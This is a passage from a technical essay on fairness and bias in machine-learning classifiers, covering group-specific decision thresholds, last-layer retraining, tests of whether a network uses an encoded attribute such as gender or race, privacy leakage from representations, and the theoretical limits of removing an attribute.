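The decisions now satisfy equalized odds. Accuracy on these faces matches that of a model that ignores gender. The score still depends on gender, and the cut-offs differ by gender to cancel that effect.

Adjusting cut-offs cannot always make error rates equal across groups. In the earlier example, half of each gender is older and the skin cue is right for 85% of men but only 75% of women, so no choice of cut-offs makes the women's predictions as accurate as the men's. Hardt and colleagues therefore also allow some predictions to be changed at random. Reversing a random one in seven of the predictions about men lowers their true positive rate from 85% to 75% and raises their false positive rate from 15%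 to 25%. This matches the women's rates, but only by making the model worse for men.

Hardt and colleagues see a benefit in this, because poor predictions for women now hurt the organisation using the model, which gives it a reason to collect better data. Their weaker criterion, *equal opportunity*, requires equal true positive rates but not equal false positive rates. If the scores are finely graded, a separate cut-off for each group can achieve it without random changes to the predictions.

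They prove that adjusting the best possible score in this way gives the best possible classifier that satisfies equalized odds. So in principle, waiting until after training to make the correction does not make the classifier worse. The guarantee is weaker for a real network, whose scores are not the best possible.

### Labels, law and privacy

All three methods need attribute labels, except for some versions of last-layer retraining. Separate classifiers need them for the training data, while standard last-layer retraining needs them only for a small set. One version that avoids them is *automatic feature reweighting*, which Hill and colleagues examined. It gives more weight to examples whose correct label the original model considered unlikely. These examples tend to come from the rare combinations, so the method balances the groups indirectly.

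Group-specific cut-offs require knowing every new person's attribute, and the standard method assumes it is recorded correctly, as *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out. Suppose 10% of recorded genders are wrong in the example with cut-offs of 0.7 for men and 0.3 for women. A woman recorded as a man never reaches 0.7, and a man recorded as a woman always passes 0.3. The site then admits 77.5% of older men and 67.5% of older women, so a gap of ten percentage points returns.

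Using the attribute in a decision can also be illegal. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It has no exception for cut-offs that correct a bias. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the exemption that had allowed insurers to charge men and women different premiums. The rules vary by field. For example, a doctor may consider a patient's sex when making a diagnosis.

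Last-layer retraining and the summed classifiers avoid part of this problem because they do not need a new person's gender. Cut-offs can also work without it. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) estimates from the input the probability that a person belongs to each group, and uses that estimate to correct the predictions. If the input is a stored representation, this works only if gender is still readable from it. It is doubtful whether guessing a person's gender is legally safer than asking for it.

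None of these methods protects privacy, because anyone who obtains the representations can train a probe to predict gender, even if the final decisions are fair. Developers who share or sell representations therefore still need a removal method, while those who release only decisions have less reason to use one.

### Where correcting the last layer falls short

A corrected final classifier also does not protect people who reuse the network. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) froze networks trained on the CelebA hair-colour task and fitted new final classifiers to the original unbalanced data, as a later user might. A network trained with Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3% with its own classifier but only 40.7% with the new one. With new classifiers, the network from last-layer retraining scored 42.2% and an ordinary one scored 40.0%. Linear probes recovered gender from all the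 networks with roughly 90% to 93% accuracy.

Deng and colleagues then trained with a penalty on the distance between the average representations of men and women with the same hair colour. For the Group DRO network, this raised worst-group accuracy with a new classifier to 64.1% and lowered the probe's accuracy from 92.5% to 72.2%. For last-layer retraining, worst-group accuracy rose only to 44.4%.

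Changing the representation can also help even when it is not reused. On UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object act as shortcuts, last-layer retraining reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.1%, while ordinary training with the penalty reached 82.7%. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining did better, with 91.3% against 83.2%.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, estimated how much of the damage lies in the last layer. They trained networks on CelebA images in which gender almost always matched hair colour, except for the last layer, which learned from balanced data. Depending on the type of network, this prevented 67% to 88% of the additional error that the skewed data would have caused. For the network at 67%, the skewed data raised the error rate from 6.0% to 21.3%, and correcting the last layer would still leave it at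 about 11%. The remaining damage is in earlier layers, which had partly failed to learn the genuine features.

Results on medical images are mixed. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that the method could improve accuracy for the worst group but left models susceptible to spurious correlations. *From Detection to Mitigation* reported more encouraging results on chest X-rays. It replaced the final layer with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the approach also worked on a second collection of X-rays.

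Part of the weakness may come from how developers fit the new classifier. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual penalty on large weights favours directions in which the representation varies a lot. If the gender direction has 25 times the variance of the skin-cue direction, giving the skin cue the same influence on the score incurs 25 times the penalty. Whitening the representation first, a step LEACE also uses, removes this preference without attribute labels. The paper reports that whitening can also improve last-layer retraining.

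Organisations that buy a model often cannot retrain even its last layer. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) simulated this situation with 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario. It tested six ways to correct the predictions of a model of which students will finish their programmes, without changing the model. The corrections moved errors from some groups to others but did not consistently reduce the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers' implementations used group size to decide who was disadvantaged.

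## Does a model that encodes an attribute use it?

Researchers who keep the attribute and correct the predictions assume that a model can encode gender without using it. Others treat encoding as a cause of unfairness. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that networks trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, eye images and skin images encode patients' age, race and sex. It reports this under the heading "Algorithmic encoding of attributes leads to fairness gaps". *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) treats encoding only as a warning sign, because a model must encode an attribute to use it as a shortcut but can also encode it without using it. It therefore proposes testing how much a model's fairness changes as the encoding gets stronger or weaker.

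### An attribute with zero weight

Let $w$ be the weights of a linear final classifier, and let $u$ be the direction in which a representation moves when only gender changes. Moving a person a distance $d$ in that direction changes the score by

$$d\,(w\cdot u)$$

If $w\cdot u=0$, gender has no effect on the score, however easily a probe can read it.

Suppose the representation of each of the thousand faces has two numbers: $g$, which is 1 for men and −1 for women, and $c$, which is 1 for an "older" skin cue and −1 for a "younger" one. The cue is right 75% of the time. The best classifier for the original data scores each face $1.39g+1.10c$, and the best one for balanced data scores it $1.10c$. Both classifiers receive the same representation, and a probe can predict gender from it perfectly. But switching the sign of $g$ changes the first classifier's score by 2.8 and doesn't affect the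 second's.

Unequal predictions across groups don't prove that a model uses the attribute either. The classifier that does not use $g$ still labels 65% of the men and 35% of the women as older, because more of the men are older. On a balanced test set, it labels half of each group as older.

In a real network, nobody knows $u$ in advance, and a probe's weights are a poor substitute for it. Kumar and colleagues showed that a probe trained to predict gender may also rely on age.

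### Disease and race in chest X-rays

Gichoya and colleagues trained a probe to predict race from a disease-detection network. They concluded that such models are likely to learn cues related to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making", as quoted in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021). The journal version, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), argues that a probe cannot establish that a model uses these cues in its decisions.

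In a toy problem with coloured shapes, an object's colour depends on whether $x_1+x_2$ is positive, and its shape on whether $x_1-x_2$ is positive. A colour classifier needs both $x_1$ and $x_2$, so a probe can read shape perfectly from the classifier's inputs, even though shape may not help predict colour. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity, because it detects every model that uses race but also flags an unknown number that don't.

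They then probed four versions of the same network for race, using the CheXpert collection of chest X-rays. The figures are AUROCs for telling each group from the other two:

| Network's earlier training | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
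| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A probe could predict race as well from a network that had not been trained on X-rays as from the disease networks. The probe's success is therefore almost no evidence of what the networks learned from disease training. A disease classifier could still use information about race, because the general-purpose features it relies on may happen to encode it.

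To look for signs of use, Glocker and colleagues first checked whether differences in performance came from the test data. They resampled the test sets so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same rates of disease. All patients shared one cut-off. A false positive for "no finding" means that the network called a sick patient healthy:

| Measure | Test data | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
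|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, "no finding" | CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| False positives, "no finding" | MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| True positives, fluid around the lungs | CheXpert | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| True positives, fluid around the lungs | MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

Resampling removed most of the difference for "no finding", so the make-up of the test data probably caused that difference. Networks trained on one collection and tested on the other also produced nearly the same differences, although both collections consist mostly of X-rays from White patients. But resampling didn't narrow the gap in detecting fluid around the lungs.

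Next, Glocker and colleagues trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. If race helps detect disease, learning it explicitly should improve disease detection, but the AUROC for disease stayed within about 0.01 of the original network's. The original network may already have been using race, which could also explain the lack of improvement. Glocker and colleagues reply that race should then be about as predictable from the original network as from the combined one, but the AUROC for race was 0.17 lower on average with the original. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a classifier can also use an attribute that the network encodes weakly.

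Finally, they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which representations vary most. In the disease network, the main direction separated healthy from sick patients and showed no obvious pattern by race or sex. In the combined network, the first direction mainly reflected sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race. These directions are at right angles, so even a network that strongly encodes sex and race can represent them largely separately from disease.

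Statistical tests found no significant difference in seven of eight comparisons between groups along the disease direction. But the disease network's scores for fluid differed significantly between Black patients and each of the other groups, even though the resampled groups had equal rates of disease. This could mean that the network uses race, that the condition looks different in some patients, or that some labels are wrong. Glocker and colleagues report no strong evidence that the networks use race, but warn that their methods could miss weak effects.

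The result may not extend to other networks. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* applied the same inspection to a chest X-ray foundation model, a network pretrained for many uses, and found that men and women differed clearly in all four main directions. But even a prominent attribute may have no influence on a particular classifier, so inspection alone cannot show whether the classifier uses it.

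### Deleting the attribute

A more direct test is to intervene. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reason that if a model uses a property, deleting that property from the representation should change its predictions. They tested this on BERT's ability to predict words, using INLP to delete grammatical properties from its last layer. They added two controls:

- **Random directions.** They removed the same number of directions, chosen at random. If this does as much damage as deleting the property, the test gives no evidence that the model uses the property.
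- **Returning the property.** After the deletion, they supplied the property's true value as an extra input and retrained the word-prediction layer. If accuracy does not recover, the deletion must have removed something else as well.

Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. It could see the words in question, which made the task easy:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Majority-class rate | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property deleted | Word accuracy, property returned |
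|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% | 97.3% |
| Type of name, if any | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% | 96.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% | 73.8% |

Elazar and colleagues deleted six properties from BERT's representations, one at a time, and found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much deleting it hurt word prediction. Part of speech clearly matters for predicting words, but deleting phrase boundaries did no harm even though a probe could read them easily. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to delete them. Removing the same number of random dimensions did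 almost as much damage, and restoring the property did not fully restore accuracy.

Whether a model uses an attribute can also depend on the task. When BERT predicted hidden words, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% after removing random directions. Because INLP removes only linearly encoded information, later layers may recover what it deletes from an early layer. After Elazar and colleagues deleted part of speech from one of the first seven layers, later layers could largely recover it.

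The most serious weakness of deletion is that it can also remove task features that correlate with the attribute. In an earlier example, a probe could predict gender with 80% accuracy from a representation that contained only each person's true age group. Removing everything that predicts gender would also remove age, and the accuracy of age predictions would fall from 100% to 50%. A researcher might conclude that the model relied on gender, although the representation contained no separate gender feature. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* makes the same point about medical images, where symptoms can differ between groups.

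The random-direction control does not detect this error, because random directions are unlikely to line up with age. Fitting the deletion separately within each age group would help. In this example, men and women in the same age group have identical representations, so there would be nothing to delete.

The test can also miss a model's use of an attribute if researchers measure only accuracy. With the 85% skin cue, for example, gender moves some scores from 0.59 to 0.96 without affecting accuracy, so researchers need to compare individual scores before and after the deletion.

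Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, applied a deletion test to 24 patient attributes. They used 230,697 X-rays, six pretrained networks and ten findings, such as an enlarged heart. For each attribute, they removed the part of the representation that it predicts linearly, retrained the final classifier and measured the drop in AUROC:

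| Attribute | AUROC of a probe for the attribute | Average drop in AUROC for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The association between an attribute and a finding explained about half of the variation in these drops, and the strength of encoding added less than one percentage point. How strongly an attribute is encoded is therefore clearly different from how useful it is. However, a retrained classifier can switch to other features, so a small drop means that it can do without the attribute, not that the original classifier ignored it. Heart failure also produces visible signs that overlap with several findings, so its larger drop may have occurred because removing it also removed features needed for the task. Kim and colleagues accordingly describe their measure as statistical dependence, not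 proof of cause. A neural network could still predict sex from the altered representations with an AUROC of 0.97.

### Changing only the attribute

Instead of deleting gender, researchers can change it and keep everything else the same. If $m(x)$ is the model's score for a person $x$ with attribute $a$, the effect of changing $a$ to $a'$ is

$$m(x\mid a\to a')-m(x)$$

This is a *counterfactual* test. It would reveal the difference between 0.59 and 0.96 immediately, even if the decision stayed the same.

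It is hard to test a model by changing only the sensitive attribute in its input. Replacing "she" with "he" in a biography leaves the person's name and other clues in place, so the test may underestimate the effect of gender. Editing a face to change its gender may also change its apparent age or leave traces of the image generator, so the test may overestimate the effect. It isn't clear what an X-ray of the same patient would look like if the patient were of a different race.

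*RoentMod* (2025) shows that chest X-rays can be edited to test what a network uses. It adds signs of disease to an image and compares the network's predictions before and after. Because it changes only signs of disease, it can reveal confusion between diseases but not whether a network uses sex or race.

A researcher could edit the representation instead of the image, replacing the gender component of a woman's 512 numbers with a man's and running the final classifier again. But like deletion, this requires identifying a component that encodes only gender.

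### Switching off interpretable features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, address this problem by splitting a network's activity into smaller parts that people can inspect. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites the numbers $x$ in one part of a network as a sum of features:

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(x)$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $v_i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is active. For example, a feature might be active mainly on language associated with women. There are 64 times as many features as numbers in $x$, but training keeps most of them at zero for any given input. The constant $b$ is the same for every input, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of $x$ that the features don't capture.

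The researchers trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses from Bias in Bios, using a small language model, Pythia-70M. In this training set, gender and profession match perfectly. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's predictions, and keep the most important ones. This left 67 features.
2. Look at the texts that activate each feature most, and judge whether it is relevant to profession. The researchers judged 55 to be irrelevant.
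3. Set those 55 features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same biographies.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features off, trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
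| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly sorted people by gender, and switching off the chosen features nearly stopped it from doing so. This is strong evidence that the classifier used gender. It is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy after deletion, because accuracy on profession rose, which is unlikely if the researchers had mainly removed features needed to predict profession. They chose the features using human judgement, without gender labels.

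That judgement is also a weakness, since a feature may combine gender and profession or appear to represent something it does not. Inspection would also miss any gender information in $\varepsilon$, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in $x$. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the analysis on a Bias in Bios classifier with more specialised autoencoders and still found that parts the autoencoders did not capture affected the predictions. Marks and colleagues note that the method needs autoencoders for the model being studied, and that training them takes a lot of compute.

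### What would settle the question for one model

To test decisively whether a model that predicts age uses gender, researchers would change the gender information in its representation, leave the final classifier unchanged, and compare each person's score before and after. The test set should be balanced, and researchers should fit any deletion of gender information within each age group. If the scores change much more than they do when random directions are altered, and a counterfactual change of gender moves them the way the training data would predict, the model almost certainly uses gender.

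Researchers can check the experiment on models for which they already know the answer, such as a classifier trained on data where gender and age match perfectly and one retrained on balanced data. If the experiment gives the same result for both, it is no use for a model in between.

A finding of no effect needs a stated margin for what counts as negligible, because a small sample can hide a real effect. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) uses equivalence tests for a related question about privacy. An equivalence test requires the whole confidence interval to fall within a range the researchers consider negligible. For an age model, the range might be a change of less than 0.01 in each age group's average score when gender is changed.

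Even then, the result applies only to the classifier tested, not to one that someone later fits to the same representation.

### Why privacy researchers object to encoding itself

Networks also encode attributes that would hardly help with their task. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, call this *overlearning*. They trained networks on several tasks and probed the last hidden layer for attributes that were almost unrelated to the labels. They measured the association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect):

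| Task | Attribute | Cramér's V | Accuracy of guessing | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face | Race | 0.035 | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Gender from a face | Which of 500 people | 0.044 | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Type of scene | 0.052 | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Score of a written review | Author | 0.033 | 15.9% | 33.1% |

The gender networks encoded race almost as well when every face in their training data was of the same race, with probe accuracies between 60.8% and 62.0%. Song and Shmatikov also found that networks trained to predict gender developed early layers similar to those of networks trained to predict the sensitive attribute. They suggest that complex data force a network to learn general features, which reveal much more than the task requires.

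Using the extra attributes would have done little to improve these networks' predictions, but encoding them can still expose the people in the photographs. Some apps compute a representation on the user's phone and send only that to a server, partly to protect privacy. Anyone who intercepts the representation and can run the same encoder on labelled examples can train a probe to predict race from it, whether or not the final classifier uses race.

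A company can also repurpose the network. Song and Shmatikov retrained the face network to identify people, using 2% to 10% as much data as the original training. The retrained network was 7 to 15 percentage points more accurate than one trained from scratch on the same small sample.

Removing a sensitive attribute offers only partial protection. Adversarial training reduced the accuracy of predicting race from 62.2% to 53.3%, but an attacker who learned to convert the altered representations back towards ordinary ones raised it to 59.4%. Known removal methods also need examples of the attribute, so they cannot target one that is absent from the training data. Song and Shmatikov conclude that regulators cannot expect companies to list everything a model has learned, and should instead control how companies apply the model.

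An attacker may want to know whether a particular patient's X-ray was in the training data, which could reveal that the patient attended a certain hospital. Askari and Golnari tested this attack on classifiers that use stored X-ray representations. They found that how strongly a representation encoded a patient's sex, race or age did not predict how easily an attacker could tell that the patient was in the training data. Using LEACE to remove the attributes left the attack's AUROC almost unchanged (0.907 before and 0.913 after), although nonlinear probes could still predict sex almost perfectly. Cutting training from 30 passes through the data to five lowered the attack's AUROC to 0.694, and the classifier detected disease just as well.

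## What removal costs when the attribute is correlated with the task

A perfect prediction of age group would let anyone guess gender correctly for 80% of the thousand faces, so a representation that supports such predictions also contains information about gender. When the task and the attribute are associated, removing the attribute completely therefore reduces accuracy on the task, whatever the method. In the tweet experiment by Akbari and colleagues, the loss of accuracy grew as the sample became more skewed, which is consistent with this.

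### A minimum error rate

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved how large the errors must be. If a model's predictions satisfy demographic parity, then

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{men}}+\mathrm{Err}_{\text{women}}\;\ge\;\big|\Pr\{Y=1\mid A=1\}-\Pr\{Y=1\mid A=0\}\big|$$

The right-hand side is the association, which is 0.6 for the thousand faces. The bound holds because demographic parity makes the model call the same share $s$ of men and women older. Since 80% of the men and 20% of the women really are older, the model must be wrong about at least $|0.8-s|$ of the men and $|s-0.2|$ of the women. These error rates add up to at least 0.6 whatever $s$ is.

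One gender's error rate is therefore at least 30%. Because the set has as many women as men, no model that satisfies demographic parity can classify more than 70% of the faces correctly. A model that knew everyone's age and gender could reach 70% by labelling five-eighths of the older men, all of the older women and three-eighths of the younger women as older, which is half of each gender. But it would mislabel 37.5% of the older men as younger and none of the older women.

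The theorem covers any representation and any classifier for a task with two labels. It doesn't depend on group sizes, so the overall error rate can be low even when a minority's is high. Suppose the shares of older people stay the same and there are 900 men and 100 women. A model could be right about every man if it wrongly classified 60 women as older. Its overall error rate would be 6%, but its error rate for women would be 60%.

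If the model only approximates demographic parity, the minimum falls by the remaining difference in selection rates. Zhao and Gordon trained networks on US census records from 1994 to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. They used adversarial training to hide gender:

| Weight on hiding gender | Overall error | Men's error plus women's error | Difference in selection rates |
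|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

At a weight of 5, most of the difference in selection rates was gone, and overall error had risen by less than one percentage point. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and barely reduced the difference further. At a weight of 5, the theorem requires the two error rates to sum to at least 16.5%, and they actually summed to 29.5%. Income is hard to predict from census records, so the network already made many errors and could make the selection rates more equal without adding many more. The theorem is most restrictive for models that would otherwise make almost no errors.

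### Fairness criteria that conflict

Demographic parity also conflicts with equalized odds. Suppose a model satisfies equalized odds, so that it calls a share $t$ of older people and a share $f$ of younger people older, whatever their gender. The selection rates for men and women then differ by

$$(t-f)\times 0.6$$

With the 85% skin cue, this is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, the gap between 71% and 29% found earlier. The gap closes only if $t=f$, meaning the predictions carry no information about age. *Legally grounded fairness objectives* (2020) proves the general result for two labels, that both criteria can hold only if the groups have equal shares of positive labels or the predictions are uninformative.

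*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) points out that the contradiction disappears if equal opportunity replaces equalized odds, since only the true positive rates must then match. The drawback remains, however. A site that admits 85% of older people of both genders and 15% of younger men would have to admit 67.5% of younger women to equalize its overall rates.

A third criterion, *sufficiency*, requires a given prediction to be right equally often for both groups, so among people the model calls older, the share who really are older should not depend on gender. With the 85% cue, that share is 96% for men and 59% for women, so decisions that satisfy equalized odds fail sufficiency. The best classifier's scores satisfy sufficiency but not equalized odds. It gives these men 0.96 and these women 0.59, which is accurate for both groups but treats people with the same cue differently. *Mapping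 the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* (Benger and Ligett) describes the two criteria as incompatible except in trivial cases, and studies how closely a model can approximate both. Someone therefore has to choose among the criteria, as *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) stresses, and deciding what to remove from a representation is partly making that choice.

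### How much information can survive

The bound on errors concerns one task, but Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, asked how much information of any kind can survive if nothing about the attribute $a$ remains. Their limit is the one in Simai and colleagues' theorem, $I(z;r)\le H(z\mid a)$, where $z$ is the original representation and $r$ the erased one. The result assumes that the eraser sees only $z$, not $a$, and that there are finitely many possible representations and attribute values, with more representations than attribute values. It also assumes that no representation occurs in both groups, so gender is perfectly readable before removal.

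A representation that records exactly the age group and gender of each of the thousand faces contains 1.72 bits, of which at most 0.72 can survive once gender is removed. The method of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues can reach this limit when the groups have the same set of probabilities in a different order, as they do here, where the age groups split 80/20 among men and 20/80 among women. The method pairs the values that have equal probabilities, which produces the code described earlier for whether a person fits the majority pattern. This code keeps all 0.72 bits but reveals nothing about age, so an eraser can keep as much information as possible and still be useless for the task.

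The paper also gives limits for partial removal, taken from earlier work by Flavio Calmon and colleagues. Let $\varepsilon(u)$ be the smallest possible leakage, in bits, for a representation that keeps at least $u$ bits about the original. Then

$$\max\{0,\;u-H(z\mid a)\}\;\le\;\varepsilon(u)\;\le\;\frac{u\,I(a;z)}{H(z)}$$

Keeping only the age group keeps 1 bit, which puts the lower limit on leakage at 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. Age reveals exactly this much about gender in these data, so no other way of keeping 1 bit could reveal less.

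If the groups' probabilities do not match, perfect removal is still possible but keeps less information than the limit allows. The method then maps some representations to their new values at random. In simulations, it removed the attribute completely, and it reached the limit when the groups' probabilities matched. INLP and LEACE kept a lot of information but leaked the attribute, while FaRM and KRaM erased the attribute but lost a lot of information. Real text embeddings required estimating the probabilities from a sample. On these, the method hid the attribute better than the other methods did and kept about as much information as the nonlinear ones.

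### Accuracy on correlated and balanced data

All of these limits apply to data in which the association holds. On a balanced test set the association is zero, so the minimum error is zero too, and removal can improve accuracy. Much also depends on whether a model merely ignores gender or makes predictions that are independent of it. With the 75% skin cue, the best possible results on the thousand faces and on a balanced test set are:

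| Model | Accuracy, correlated data | Accuracy, balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the cue and gender | 80% | 50% |
| Uses only the cue | 75% | 75% |
| Predictions independent of gender on the correlated data | 62% | 69% |

The cue is also correlated with gender, because 65% of the men and 35% of the women have an "older" cue. To make its predictions independent of gender, the third model has to predict against the cue for some men or some women, which lowers its accuracy on both test sets. It is still much more accurate on balanced data than the model that uses gender.

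Experiments confirm that removal can help when the correlation is absent from the test data. Alvi and colleagues' gain from 70% to 86% came from such a test. More recent methods remove unwanted features from networks that are already trained. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) splits a representation into parts and suppresses those that seem to act as shortcuts, which raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA without retraining. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reports a 22.6% improvement on Waterbirds after removing background features. Both methods resemble the second row of the table more than the third, because neither makes the representation independent of an attribute.

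Fairness researchers have the same dispute. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) proves that ideal data distributions always exist on which the most accurate classifier is also fair, and argues that researchers should measure accuracy on such data. Blum and Stangl (2020), cited in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026), showed that requiring equal opportunity can recover the best classifier when the training data under-represent a disadvantaged group's positive examples or have noisier labels for that group.

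This argument is convincing if the labels are biased or the correlation is an artifact of data collection. It is weaker when the association is real, as with sex and breast cancer, because a balanced test set would not represent the patients a hospital sees, and removing the attribute would make the model less accurate for those patients.

Removing an attribute can also damage other tasks that correlate with it. *MANCE* (2026) measures this on CelebA by testing the five attributes most correlated with the erased one separately from the five least correlated. A large difference between the two groups suggests that a method removes whatever correlates with its target. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) tries to prevent such damage by separating the task from the attribute before erasure. This raised worst-group accuracy on all four datasets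 for every erasure method tested.

### What the task label reveals by itself

In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) use the term *fundamental leakage* for what the task label itself reveals about an attribute. They argue that a useful representation must reveal at least this much, so a realistic goal is to reveal nothing more.

Even that goal is impossible to meet if it covers every possible attribute. Stadler and colleagues assume that each input could have any label with some probability, for instance because of labelling errors. Under this assumption, if a representation raises the accuracy of predicting age from 50% to 75%, a factor of 1.5, an attacker can guess some attribute from the representation at least 1.5 times as accurately as from the age label alone. Their theorem does not identify the attribute, which may be one that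 nobody cares about.

He and colleagues therefore protect one chosen attribute and separate two sources of information about it. The first is what the task label reveals. If an attacker knows only age groups and compares a random man with a random woman, the man is older and the woman younger in 64% of pairs, they are in the same age group in 32%, and the reverse holds in 4%. Counting ties as half, the AUROC for gender is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. For an association $\beta$, the general formula is

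$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac12+\frac{|\beta|}{2}$$

The second source is *conditional leakage*, the information about gender in the representation among people in the same age group. He et al. measure it by comparing men only with women who have the same task label. A score of 0.5 means an attacker has learned nothing about gender beyond what the label gives.

Without conditional leakage, no attack on the thousand faces can exceed an AUROC of 0.80. A higher value therefore proves conditional leakage, but a lower value does not rule it out. In an extreme example, the code for "fits the majority pattern" alone gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for gender, but an attacker who also knows that a person is older can tell that the person is a man if the code shows that they fit the pattern.

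### Why two kinds of guardedness conflict

LEACE and SPLINCE make the average representations of men and women equal across the whole dataset, which He and colleagues call global linear guardedness. Within-label guardedness requires the averages for men and women to be equal among older people and, separately, among younger people. He and colleagues prove that the two kinds of guardedness cannot hold together if age and gender are associated and a linear classifier can still use the representation to predict age.

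Let $\pi$ be the share of older people, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ the shares of men among older and younger people, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the average representations of the two age groups. Let $c_1$ and $c_0$ be the covariances between the representation and gender within each age group. The total covariance then splits into

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,a)=\pi c_1+(1-\pi)c_0+\pi(1-\pi)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

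Global guardedness makes the left side zero, and within-label guardedness makes $c_1$ and $c_0$ zero. If both hold, the last term must also be zero. That requires either no association ($\rho_1=\rho_0$) or equal averages for older and younger people, in which case no linear classifier can predict age.

SPLINCE cannot avoid the conflict, because preserving the covariance with age means leaving some covariance with gender within at least one age group. Nonlinear erasure has a similar problem. If a representation is independent of gender but still informative about age, it must contain some information about gender among people of the same age group. This is the same conflict as the one between demographic parity and equalized odds, but in the representation.

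### The cost for the thousand faces

Suppose an age score averages 1 point higher for older people than for younger people of the same gender, and is otherwise unrelated to gender. Because a larger share of the men are older, men average 0.6 points higher overall. Global guardedness requires men and women to have the same average score. If erasure keeps the 1-point difference within each gender, it must therefore lower men's scores by 0.6 points relative to women's. On average, an older man then scores only 0.4 points above a younger woman, while an older woman scores 1.6 points above a younger man.

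He and colleagues turn this into a prediction. They assume that the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in all four groups. If the original score ranks older above younger people with an AUROC of 0.90 within each gender, the AUROC for pairs of different genders after erasure is

$$\Phi\big((1\mp\beta)\,\Phi^{-1}(0.90)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The minus sign applies to an older man and a younger woman, and the plus sign to an older woman and a younger man:

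| Pair | Share of pairs | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older man, younger woman | 64% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Same gender | 32% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
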